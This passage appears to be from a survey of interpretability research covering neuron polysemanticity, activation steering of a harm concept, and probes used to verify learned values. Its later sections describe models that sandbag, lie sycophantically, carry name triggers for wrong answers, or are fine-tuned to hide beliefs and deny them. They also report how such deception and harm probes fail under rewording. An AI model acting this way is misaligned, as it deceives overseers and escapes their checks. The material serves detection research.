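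Neurons mix concepts mostly in their weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a single concept was about as easy to recognise in a neuron's strongest activations as in a transcoder latent's, but that neurons did noticeably worse than latents across the full range of activations. If the network can predict text nearly as well without the weak activations, much of the apparent polysemanticity may have little effect on what it does.

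A small average rise in loss can hide large increases on a few tokens. If all tokens started with the same loss and only one in a hundred depended on weak activations, the loss on those tokens could nearly quadruple while the average rose by 2.9%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) similarly objects that the results depend on the texts used, and suggests testing gibberish, system prompts and attempts to make a model misbehave. These tests would be particularly useful for a concept like harm, because harmful requests are a small part of ordinary text.

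### Neurons inside dictionaries

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that trained dictionaries partly reproduce individual neurons. Many transcoder latents had nearly the same input and output directions as a single neuron. In late layers, the share of all latent activations that came from these latents ranged from 58% in the smallest Gemma model to 83% in the largest. These latents were much less common in early layers.

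In a transcoder with about 32,000 latents, 94% of the latents that matched a neuron reappeared in a run with a different seed, compared with about 9% of the others. Disagreement between seeds may therefore come mostly from latents that match no neuron, at least in transcoders, which are trained to approximate a layer of neurons.

Neurons did much worse on very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best latent and the best neuron and checked the text that activated each most strongly. The latent's text contained the phrase 76% of the time, and the neuron's almost never did. Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more of them, reached 20%. The network may well represent these phrases, but it needs several neurons to do so.

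### The neuron that adds "John"

A neuron can respond to many inputs and still have the same effect each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge neurons by the vector they add to the model's activations. They read these vectors with the J-lens, which translates a vector from the middle of a model into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

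One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both on a prompt about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. The neuron looks mixed if it is judged by the topics of these prompts instead of by the word it adds. It adds "John" when its activation is negative, since only its negative activations occur with the gate open. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

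Looking at outputs reduces the dependence on human categories but doesn't remove it. The apostle and the nickname of a program are different concepts that share a name, so the neuron has one meaning if we count words and two if we count what the words refer to. The 1% figure also counts cases in which two concepts appear together, which would never include a neuron that added "harm" through one pole and "care" through the other. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy positions in the text distort the average on which the lens is based, and describe an improved version of the lens.

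### More neurons in larger models

A reply to Cammarata and to Tigges and colleagues came in late November 2026 from a group that writes as inneratom-ai, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token. In the largest Gemma 3 model the share was 21.5%, down from 37.9% in the smallest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is about twenty times as high. The number rose in all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token:

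| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions the count of 320 neurons. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the one expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%.

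Neurons in the other experts may also look cleaner because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with k-means made the neurons look almost as selective as the router's sorting did. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

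None of this directly contradicts the 90% estimate, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could have one job. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of that estimate. But a prediction that uses so many neurons may still be hard to explain, even if each neuron is readable. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons, but they were explaining one grammatical choice, and they set the other neurons to their average activations instead of zero.

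Even if each neuron stands for one concept, a concept may need several neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average, from a mean of 0.57, while removing any one of them had almost no effect. Keeping the six, along with four neurons that matter for many kinds of prompt, and removing the other 86,006 in those layers changed the probability by only 0.08. Their search found thousands of such groups. However, a group of at most 128 neurons could account for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts.

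### Mixed sets and the words people have for them

Thousands of neurons are active on every token, so the sets of inputs that activate them must overlap heavily. This doesn't by itself show that the network's concepts overlap. In Olah's four-neuron code for coloured shapes, for example, the neurons' sets overlap only because each neuron responds to an arbitrary half of the colour-shape pairs. If Cammarata is right that such arbitrary groupings are rare, the neurons' sets are much closer to being concepts, and their overlap is good evidence for the overlapping-sets model.

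On this view, the cat-and-car neuron represents an ordinary set that overlaps with others. The set of V shapes includes some cat faces and some car fronts, and other neurons distinguish fur from metal. The set looks mixed only to someone who has words for cats and cars but not for the shape. A researcher could test this by showing the network an unfamiliar object with the same outline, and by checking whether later neurons use the signal in the same way for cats and cars. The older view would fit better if later layers used the V shape as evidence of a cat in one circuit and of a car in another, and never used what the two have in common.

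With "John", the context supplies what the neuron leaves open. Suppose the neuron contributes $j = 1$ on both prompts and another neuron contributes $s = 1$ only when the text concerns scripture. A later neuron with the activation

$$\max(0,\; j + s - 1.5)$$

is active on the Gospel prompt, with a value of 0.5, and inactive on the one about passwords. It picks out the intersection of two sets, just as a group of latents does. Superposition also relies on other active units to settle what an ambiguous neuron means, so successful disambiguation fits both accounts. They differ in what happens when a researcher strengthens the neuron in a new context. If its meaning really is "John", doing so in a prompt about the Beatles should make "John" more likely there too.

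Graded prototypes are most useful for explaining a neuron's weaker activations. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines seems to represent a concept with a clear centre and a gradual edge, whereas interference from superposition should produce weak activations on unrelated things. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the broader activations of a polysemantic neuron form several coherent clusters, so describing such a neuron would require several prototypes. Removing weak activations also does little harm, which suggests that the network makes limited use of them.

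## Editing a learned value under each model

A chatbot's disposition to avoid harm combines a concept that picks out harmful cases with a response to those cases. An editor can change either part. The three models differ on what such an edit consists of, how its effect grows with its size, and what else it changes.

### Three kinds of edit

In a crisp partition, an editor can relabel a cell or move its border. Relabelling changes how the network treats the cases in a cell, but not which cases the cell contains. If the network used to help with everything in the harm cell and now refuses, the change applies equally to assault, insult and torture, however far each lies from the border. Moving the border changes only the cases between the old border and the new one. In the harm-and-care example, the border is the line where injury equals healing. If the border moves so that an act counts as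 harm only when its injury exceeds its healing by more than 1, surgery falls in the care cell. If the excess has to be more than 3, insult falls there too, because the partition has only two cells.

With overlapping sets, the edit removes or adds one set's contribution to the activation vector. If harm has the direction $w$, with length 1, removing it gives

$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w.$$

The edit moves surgery from (3, 3) to (0, 3), but surgery stays fully in the care set because only its component along $w$ changes.

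With graded prototypes, an editor can shift a prototype or pull cases towards it. Shifting the harm prototype from (4, 0) to (5, 0) raises torture's harm grade from 0.20 to 0.41 and lowers insult's from 0.67 to 0.41, so a change meant for the extreme cases also regrades the mild ones. Pulling moves each case part of the way to a prototype $p$:

$$x' = x + t\,(p - x), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

| Model | Edit | Effect of a larger edit | Side effects |
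|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp partition | relabel a cell or move its border | none on a case until it changes cells, then the full effect | a neighbouring cell gains what one cell loses |
| Overlapping sets | remove or add one set's contribution | membership changes at the cut-off and stays changed | only on sets whose directions are not perpendicular |
| Graded prototypes | shift a prototype or pull cases towards it | grows smoothly, then weakens if a case passes the prototype | largest on nearby concepts |

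Relabelling a cell, moving a border or shifting a prototype changes how later layers treat a vector, so it generally means changing the network's weights. Steering changes the vectors instead of the weights. If a border is flat, moving every vector in one direction has the same effect as moving the border the same distance in the opposite direction.

### A fixed step and a target point

Most steering methods add the same vector to every case, whatever its starting point. The table compares this fixed step with the two other ways of moving a case.

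| Act | Start | Injury reduced by 2 | Harm's contribution removed | Halfway to the care prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | (8, 0) | (6, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 2) |
| Assault | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Surgery | (3, 3) | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (1.5, 3.5) |
| Insult | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Bandaging | (0, 4) | (−2, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

Subtracting 2 from injury removes surgery and insult from the harm set, which begins at 1.5, but leaves assault and torture in it. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore removes the mildest harms first and the worst last. Removing torture would require subtracting more than 6.5, which would give bandaging a large negative injury value that no real act has.

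After the small step, bandaging is still in the care set and outside the harm set, so the overlapping-sets model predicts no change. In the prototype model, its care grade falls from 1 to 0.67 because it has moved away from the care prototype. If steering against harm made a network handle bandaging as a worse example of care, that would be evidence for the prototype model.

A fixed step can also go too far. Assault starts at a squared distance of 32 from the care prototype. Reducing its injury by 4 brings the squared distance down to 16, but reducing it by 8 moves assault to (−4, 0), where the squared distance is 32 again. In general, adding $\alpha v$ brings a case closest to $p$ when

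$$\alpha = \frac{v \cdot (p - x)}{\|v\|^2},$$

so the best dose depends on where the case starts. Pulling a case towards a target point cannot overshoot, because the squared distance shrinks by the factor $(1-t)^2$ until it reaches zero. The drawback is that a full pull puts every act at (0, 4), where the network could no longer tell torture or surgery from bandaging.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to edit character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It collects activations with and without the trait, then subtracts the mean of the second group from the mean of the first. Adding this vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait, for example when fine-tuning has introduced it by accident. Developers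 can also use the vector to monitor a model.

A persona vector combines two of the models. The two means resemble prototypes, but the editor uses the difference between them as a direction. In the example, the step from the harm prototype to the care prototype is (−4, 4). This step moves assault exactly to the care prototype, but it moves surgery to (−1, 7), which is no closer to the care prototype than before. Half the step would have moved surgery to (1, 5) and raised its care grade from 0.37 to 0.82.

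The description also determines which concept the vector represents. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines the trait "evil" as actively seeking to harm people "out of malice and hatred", with deception and cruelty as tools. This definition excludes harm caused by carelessness, such as a surgeon's, but includes lies that a person might not count as harm. Subtracting an "evil" vector could therefore leave negligent advice unchanged.

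Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied the method to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. For misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, steering averaged a trait score of 71.3 out of 100, slightly above the 69.4 from asking for the behaviour in the prompt. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. So a vector can strengthen a general tendency but does poorly at supplying facts about a person. Even where steering worked, the output was much less coherent. Across all behaviours, coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting.

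A vector that changes a trait is also not necessarily the network's own direction for that trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made vectors for roles rivalled one built specifically to reduce sycophancy.

### Dose and overshoot

As Bas and Novak increased the steering strength, the trait score rose, peaked at a low to moderate strength and then fell. The prototype model predicts this rise and fall, as does the limit on moving a case to an archetype. But coherence and relevance fell steadily over the same range and approached zero at high strengths. A judge is unlikely to find manipulation in incoherent text, so the incoherence could explain the fall in the trait score without any prototype. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting, kept improving with stronger steering.

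Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. For each behaviour, they found the widest range of doses at which the text did not degenerate, then measured five doses within it. The effects in that range were close to linear. So most of the overshoot seems to disappear when broken text is excluded, although the usable range may simply end before a case would reach the prototype.

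Each straight line averages over many prompts, which may switch suddenly at different doses, so the lines aren't evidence against sharp borders. A researcher would have to plot each prompt separately to see whether it switches suddenly.

*AxBench*, a 2025 comparison of steering methods on the language model Gemma 2, found that stronger steering always made answers follow the instruction less well. As steering grew stronger in earlier layers, the concept appeared more strongly in the answers and then less strongly, while in later layers it mostly kept getting stronger. If the peak came from passing a prototype, we would expect some sign of it in later layers as well. Damage to the model's computation fits these results better, since a large push in an early layer has more computation left to disrupt.

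Methods that use location directly provide better evidence for target points. Moving a vector towards the centre of a local region worked better than adding the centre as a direction, and moving along the curve on which the weekdays lie worked better than cutting across it. Neither result favours prototypes in particular.

### Finding the direction to edit

Removing one set's contribution requires knowing its direction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding directions for 500 concepts per layer. A judge model scored each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. An answer that includes the concept but ignores the instruction therefore gets an overall score of zero.

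Each detection score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both tasks.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
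| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder latent | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Simple methods beat autoencoders at both detecting concepts and steering, and prompting beat everything else at steering. The probe's scores are more informative about the three models. A probe's direction is the shortest way across its flat border, so it should be the most efficient direction for steering if only crossing a border mattered. The probe detected concepts almost perfectly, but it steered less than half as well as the difference in means. The shortest way across may lead to vectors that no real input produces, whereas the difference in means points from one group of real examples towards another. That fits prototypes, but it also fits overlapping sets, because the difference in means reasonably estimates what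 membership in a set adds.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automated process that produced their concept labels often favoured single words over broader ideas, so bad labels may partly explain the autoencoders' poor result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B. They matched latents to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum after filtering. On several forums, the chosen latents steered about as well as the LoRA baseline from *AxBench*, but overall they steered less well than prompting.

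Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each latent. They present this as a change from *AxBench*, but Wu and colleagues report doing the same for each concept there, so better labels and selection are more likely to explain the improvement. Prompting improved as well, perhaps because the new labels were simpler. The result shows that some latents work well for steering some concepts. Someone who needs to edit harm in particular cannot limit the task to the 50 easiest concepts, and may find that no latent matches harm.

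Their method sets a latent to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed amount. It specifies a target for one coordinate, so it falls between adding a direction and moving to a target point. Setting injury to zero would remove both torture and surgery from the harm set, and surgery would keep its healing value. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless call steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

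### Neurons as handles, and knowledge that stays

A neuron already adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, so an editor can use that vector without training a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. In the open models they tested, these neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. At detecting harmful text, the neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

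This fits the overlapping-sets model, in which one can add a unit's contribution by itself. We would expect the weaker detection if a single neuron covers only part of "harmful text", or a set with a slightly different border. But a vector that steers well could also point towards a prototype, and comparable average scores cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Shone and Dunlap also examined unlearning, training a network to forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Hiding resembles relabelling a cell, because the network still distinguishes the cases and has the information but responds differently. Removing a contribution would remove the information. A test of the network's answers can give the same score either way.

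In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. Deleting one neuron is therefore unlikely to delete a fact. The same may be true of a learned value, but the unlearning results concern knowledge, and a disposition to avoid harm may be stored differently. The results are still a reason to doubt that a changed response implies a changed concept.

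### Side effects on other behaviours

Ong and colleagues made the most systematic measurements of an edit's side effects. They steered two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B towards about 50 behaviours each, and a judge scored every answer from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. Depending on the model, 33–50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, which is about 22–33 per edit. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points. Steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects come from the particular vectors rather than from disturbing the model in general.

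The number of side effects varied widely. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards taking the initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only 9. This is mildly encouraging for editing values related to harm, although safety behaviours fitted into the overall pattern differently in the two model families.

A single pattern, ranging from elaborate answers to terse ones, explained about 64% of the variance in side effects. An editor who makes a model more thorough may also make it explain more and take more initiative, since all three involve saying more. But length alone accounted for at most 19% of the effects, and about half of the significant effects barely changed after Ong and colleagues removed the main pattern.

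The cosine similarity between two concept directions poorly predicted how much editing one concept affected the other, contrary to the simplest prediction of the superposition model, that an edit spills over in proportion to this cosine. Raw cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so no such measure can fully predict side effects that depend on which behaviour is steered. Of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

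Suppose, for example, that a network reads thoroughness from the first coordinate and uncertainty from the second, but the steering vectors are $(1, 0.5)$ for thoroughness and $(-0.5, 1)$ for uncertainty. Adding the first vector also raises uncertainty by 0.5, and adding the second also lowers thoroughness by 0.5. The two vectors are perpendicular, however, so their cosine predicts no side effects.

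Ong and colleagues therefore used separate vectors for steering and for reading. They predicted the effect of behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ as

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j,$$

where $v_i$ is the steering vector, $r_j$ is a probe in a later layer, and the matrix $W$ estimates how a change travels between the two layers. They fitted $W$ and the probes to ordinary, unsteered text. Among the top tenth of predicted side effects, the method got the direction of change right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. The overlapping-sets model can accommodate this result, but only by giving up the idea that one direction both detects a concept and changes it.

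Under the prototype model, an edit should change the nearest concepts most. Similarity between the written descriptions of two behaviours correlated at only 0.07–0.10 with the measured effects, so closeness in meaning was almost useless for predicting them. Nobody measured the distance between prototypes in activation space, so this isn't a fair test of closeness there. Similar steering vectors did tend to have similar side effects. When Ong and colleagues predicted a behaviour's side effects by copying those of the behaviour with the most similar vector, the prediction correlated at 0.47–0.52 with the actual side effects.

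Anthropic reported in 2024 that latents apparently related to gender bias could significantly affect age bias, but also found a "neutrality" latent that reduced bias on nine social dimensions. For an editor, the first result is an unwanted side effect, while the second is the purpose of the edit. Nested sets explain the second result well, since an edit to a broad concept should reach everything inside it, as an edit to harm should also affect poisoning.

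Effects on apparently unrelated subjects are harder to explain by nesting. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on three models. Steering against hallucination (false or unsupported statements) shifted agreement with political opinions anywhere from 25% rightward to 28% leftward, depending on the model. This reversal suggests that the shifts come more from accidents of how each network arranges its directions, as superposition would predict, than from a stable closeness between the two concepts. The shifts remained even though the standard procedure discarded edits that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much.

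One of the five methods, ACE, comes close to a target-point edit. It finds the direction between the two groups' means and moves each vector's component along that direction towards its average in the group without the behaviour. ACE was one of the two most effective methods against bias. But every method had substantial side effects, so moving vectors towards a target along one direction is not enough to prevent them.

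### What the averages leave out

The partition model's main prediction is that if an edit relabels the harm cell, insult and torture should change together, while a case just across the border should not change. This prediction has hardly been tested. The steering studies report averages over prompts, and the same average could result from a complete change in half the cases or half a change in all of them. Unlearning comes closer to a test because it changes what a network does with a subject, but the known results are not sorted by each case's distance from a border.

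No one has compared a fixed step with a full target-point edit on the same harmful acts while tracking care separately. The comparison would need few acts beyond the example's torture, surgery and bandaging. With the fixed step, surgery should stop counting as harm before torture does, while the full target-point edit should move both to the same point. The fixed step should make bandaging a worse example of care only under the prototype model.

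## Verifying a learned value under each model

After a developer trains or edits a chatbot to avoid harm, a check of the result could support three different claims. The first is that the network represents harm, meaning that its activation vectors contain information that separates harmful cases from harmless ones. The second is that the network's concept of harm applies to the same cases as the concept the developer intended. The third is that the network's concept governs what the chatbot does.

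Any of these can fail while another holds. A network may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but help with both. It may refuse everything in its harm set, but that set may leave out negligent advice. It may also refuse the right requests only because they contain alarming words.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents the concept | a probe that works on new kinds of input, where simpler cues cannot explain its success | a high score on more inputs from the same source |
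| The extension matches the intended one | labelled cases from every part of the intended extension and from just outside it | success on typical cases |
| The concept governs behaviour | a change in behaviour when a researcher alters only the concept's representation | correct behaviour, or a probe that predicts it |

### What a passed test covers

Suppose the network classifies every test case as intended. In a crisp partition with convex cells, a few correct results settle many other cases. If insult at (2, 0) and torture at (8, 0) both fall in the harm cell, so does assault, which lies between them. Testing more cases deep inside the cell adds nothing, so the informative cases are those near the border. A tester can find the border by taking a harmful and a harmless case, testing the point halfway between them, and repeating this on the half where the classification changes. Ten rounds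 locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the original distance. This gives only one point on the border, and fixing a flat border in a space of 4,096 dimensions takes 4,096 such points, or about 41,000 tests.

With overlapping sets, the rule that combines concepts needs its own test, even if the network represents each concept perfectly. A punch in the street and a punch in a boxing ring may cause the same injury, but the boxer has consented to the risk. A developer may want a chatbot to help plan the boxing punch but not the street punch. Ten yes-or-no features, such as consent, emergency and age, give 45 pairs of features and 1,024 full combinations of values. If the sets come from an autoencoder, the harm latent may also miss a whole kind of harm because of absorption. Even a set that classifies every observed act correctly may misclassify others.

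With graded membership, someone has to choose a threshold. In the version with the harm prototype at assault, a threshold of 0.5 counts assault and insult as harm. A network with this concept would pass any test made up only of these typical cases, but it would miss torture, which has a grade of only 0.20. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would include torture but also the friendly greeting, which has the same grade, so no threshold could correct this concept.

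### Three hundred cases without a failure

Suppose a chatbot correctly handles 300 typical harmful requests, drawn at random from all the typical ones. If its true failure rate on such requests is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. This drops to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} = 0.0099,$$

so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

If 5% of real requests are atypical and the test included none of them, the chatbot could fail on every one. The overall failure rate could then be as high as

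$$0.95 \times 0.0099 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.059,$$

or almost 6%. A random sample of 300 from all real requests would include about 15 atypical ones. If the chatbot handles those correctly too, the bound for the atypical group is $1 - 0.05^{1/15}$, or about 18%.

| Cases passed without a failure | Bound for typical requests | Bound for atypical requests | Bound overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 typical | 1% | none | 6% |
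| 285 typical, 15 atypical | 1% | 18% | 1% |
| 300 typical, 300 atypical | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Someone who looks only at the last column could easily find the second row reassuring, because an 18% failure rate in a group that makes up 5% of requests adds only 0.9 percentage points to the overall rate. Lowering the bound for atypical requests to 1% requires a sample of about 300 of them, obtained either by drawing about 6,000 requests at random or by deliberately looking for atypical ones.

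The arithmetic is the same under all three models, but each requires extra testing on a different group of cases. These are the cases near a border for a partition, each important combination of features for overlapping sets, and the cases far from the prototype for a graded concept. Torture belongs only to the last group. For overlapping sets, bounding the failure rate at 1% for each of the 45 pairs of features would take about 13,500 cases.

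### Harm probes on unfamiliar requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, fitted harm probes to the last layer of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each probe learned to separate ordinary instructions from one collection of harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on further examples from the same sources, but recognised between 0% and 43% of the requests in two other harmful collections. They also classed 79–95% of an unfamiliar set of harmless instructions as harmless, so they treated most unfamiliar requests as harmless whether or not they were.

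To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63–92% of these rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83–100% of the rewrites as harmless. They also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases scored 84–100% on the original test, so a high score on that test is little evidence that a probe detects harm.

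In terms of sets, each probe had picked out the requests phrased like those in one collection, and these matched the harmful requests only in the probe's training data. In terms of prototypes, it had measured how close a request was to a typical one from that collection. Both descriptions fit. The failure doesn't show that the networks lack a concept of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were harmful, the models were right about 96.5–99.8% of the harmful ones and nearly all the harmless ones. But these scores cover only the original requests, and a model that would misclassify the bread question could still have got the same scores.

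Each probe was trained on one harmful source and one harmless source, so more varied training data should help. Neurons used to detect harmful text would need the same tests on unfamiliar sources.

### Truth under negation, counting and odd wording

Truth is easier to label than harm, which makes failures easier to interpret. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes in Llama 3.1 8B to simple sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated the true sentences from the false ones almost perfectly. But in layers 4–10 they misclassified nearly all negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." Probes fitted to the same simple sentences in the middle layers classified negated sentences well. The early probes had learned a combination of truth and sentence form, which a test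 without negations could not have revealed.

Counting caused a different failure. Scores here are AUROCs, like the detection scores in *AxBench*, so 0.5 is chance. A probe fitted to claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on similar claims about five cities. A probe fitted to the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the information was present but the first probe did not detect it.

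Unusual wording can make the information itself harder to read. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation, and fitted new probes to the altered statements so that the probes did not have to transfer from ordinary wording. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC on simple facts started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the wording became less predictable to the model. On multiple-choice questions, it fell about as steeply for those the model normally answers correctly. Some of the alterations are unlikely in ordinary use, but people do write to chatbots with typos and in other languages.

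A case can therefore be atypical in its wording or in its content. A poisoning described in broken French is still a typical poisoning. A harm test needs some cases where only the wording is unusual and others where only the harm is.

### One direction for truth or many

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, fitted probes on seven datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic, to predict whether a model had answered correctly. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes transferred well only between similar tasks. Even a probe fitted to six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe fitted to that dataset.

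*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes transferred much better among five kinds of truth, including ethical statements such as "I told the jury the correct information." But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie in that setting because it violates what the user expects. One could reasonably reject that label, in which case the low score would not show that the probes failed.

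A probe fitted to all the domains together worked well on each, so a general truth direction exists. This is compatible with the result of Azizian and colleagues, who tested on a held-out task, because a direction that fits every known domain may still fail on a new one. A check that succeeds on a base model may also not hold after fine-tuning. Probes fitted to four of the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama 70B but 0.62 in the chat version.

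Ying and colleagues also tested the third claim by steering Llama 8B on about 1,000 factual questions and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct answer exceeded that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one domain widened this gap by 0.05 on average. The general direction, which was best at detecting truth across domains, narrowed it by 0.07, so it did not make the model's answers more truthful. Both effects are small, and the general direction also reflects sycophancy, which the questions didn't involve.

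### Deception and the threshold that moved

Changing the subject matter is a weak test of a probe if the format stays the same. *Rift* (2026), a study of Qwen2.5-1.5B, fitted a probe to lies about one subject and tested it on another, using geography, science and history. It reports an AUROC of 1.000 for every pair of subjects, but acknowledges that the probe may have detected the template that the lies shared.

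In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fitted a probe to role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it in entirely different situations: two insider-trading scenarios and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. It scored 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61. Probes fitted to the new situations scored 0.87–0.95, so again the information was present. Restricting the role-play probe to 8–15 directions, chosen with the help of labelled examples from the new situation, raised the two lower scores to about 0.93 and 0.83. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of what they seemed to encode, without any examples from the new situations, those scores were 0.88 and 0.66. Someone checking a chatbot for an unforeseen kind of deception would have no labelled examples of it, so they could use only the second method.

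Lies that a model learns in training may differ from lies it tells on request. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One kind acts on a belief that the user is female, for instance by choosing feminine endings in a French translation, but denies knowing the user's gender. They looked for the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning and tested whether some models also used them on new tasks. The first probe below reads the activations for the answer, and the second reads them when the model replies to "did you lie?". The third detector uses the model's answers to unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed.

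| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

In the first row, the probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but its balanced accuracy was almost at chance because its threshold did not suit the new cases. The team had set that threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how an earlier study had set its threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73%.

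A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest on trained lies, at 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the team had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting that probes effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that models don't put into words. Some of its data come from models fine-tuned to answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a man's first name. Whether such a wrong answer is a lie depends on what the model believes, and Cooney and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may teach a reflex rather than lying, or change the belief itself. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concludes more generally that without examples we can confidently call strategic deception, it is hard to test whether a detector would generalise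 to it.

### Clear, technical and contested concepts

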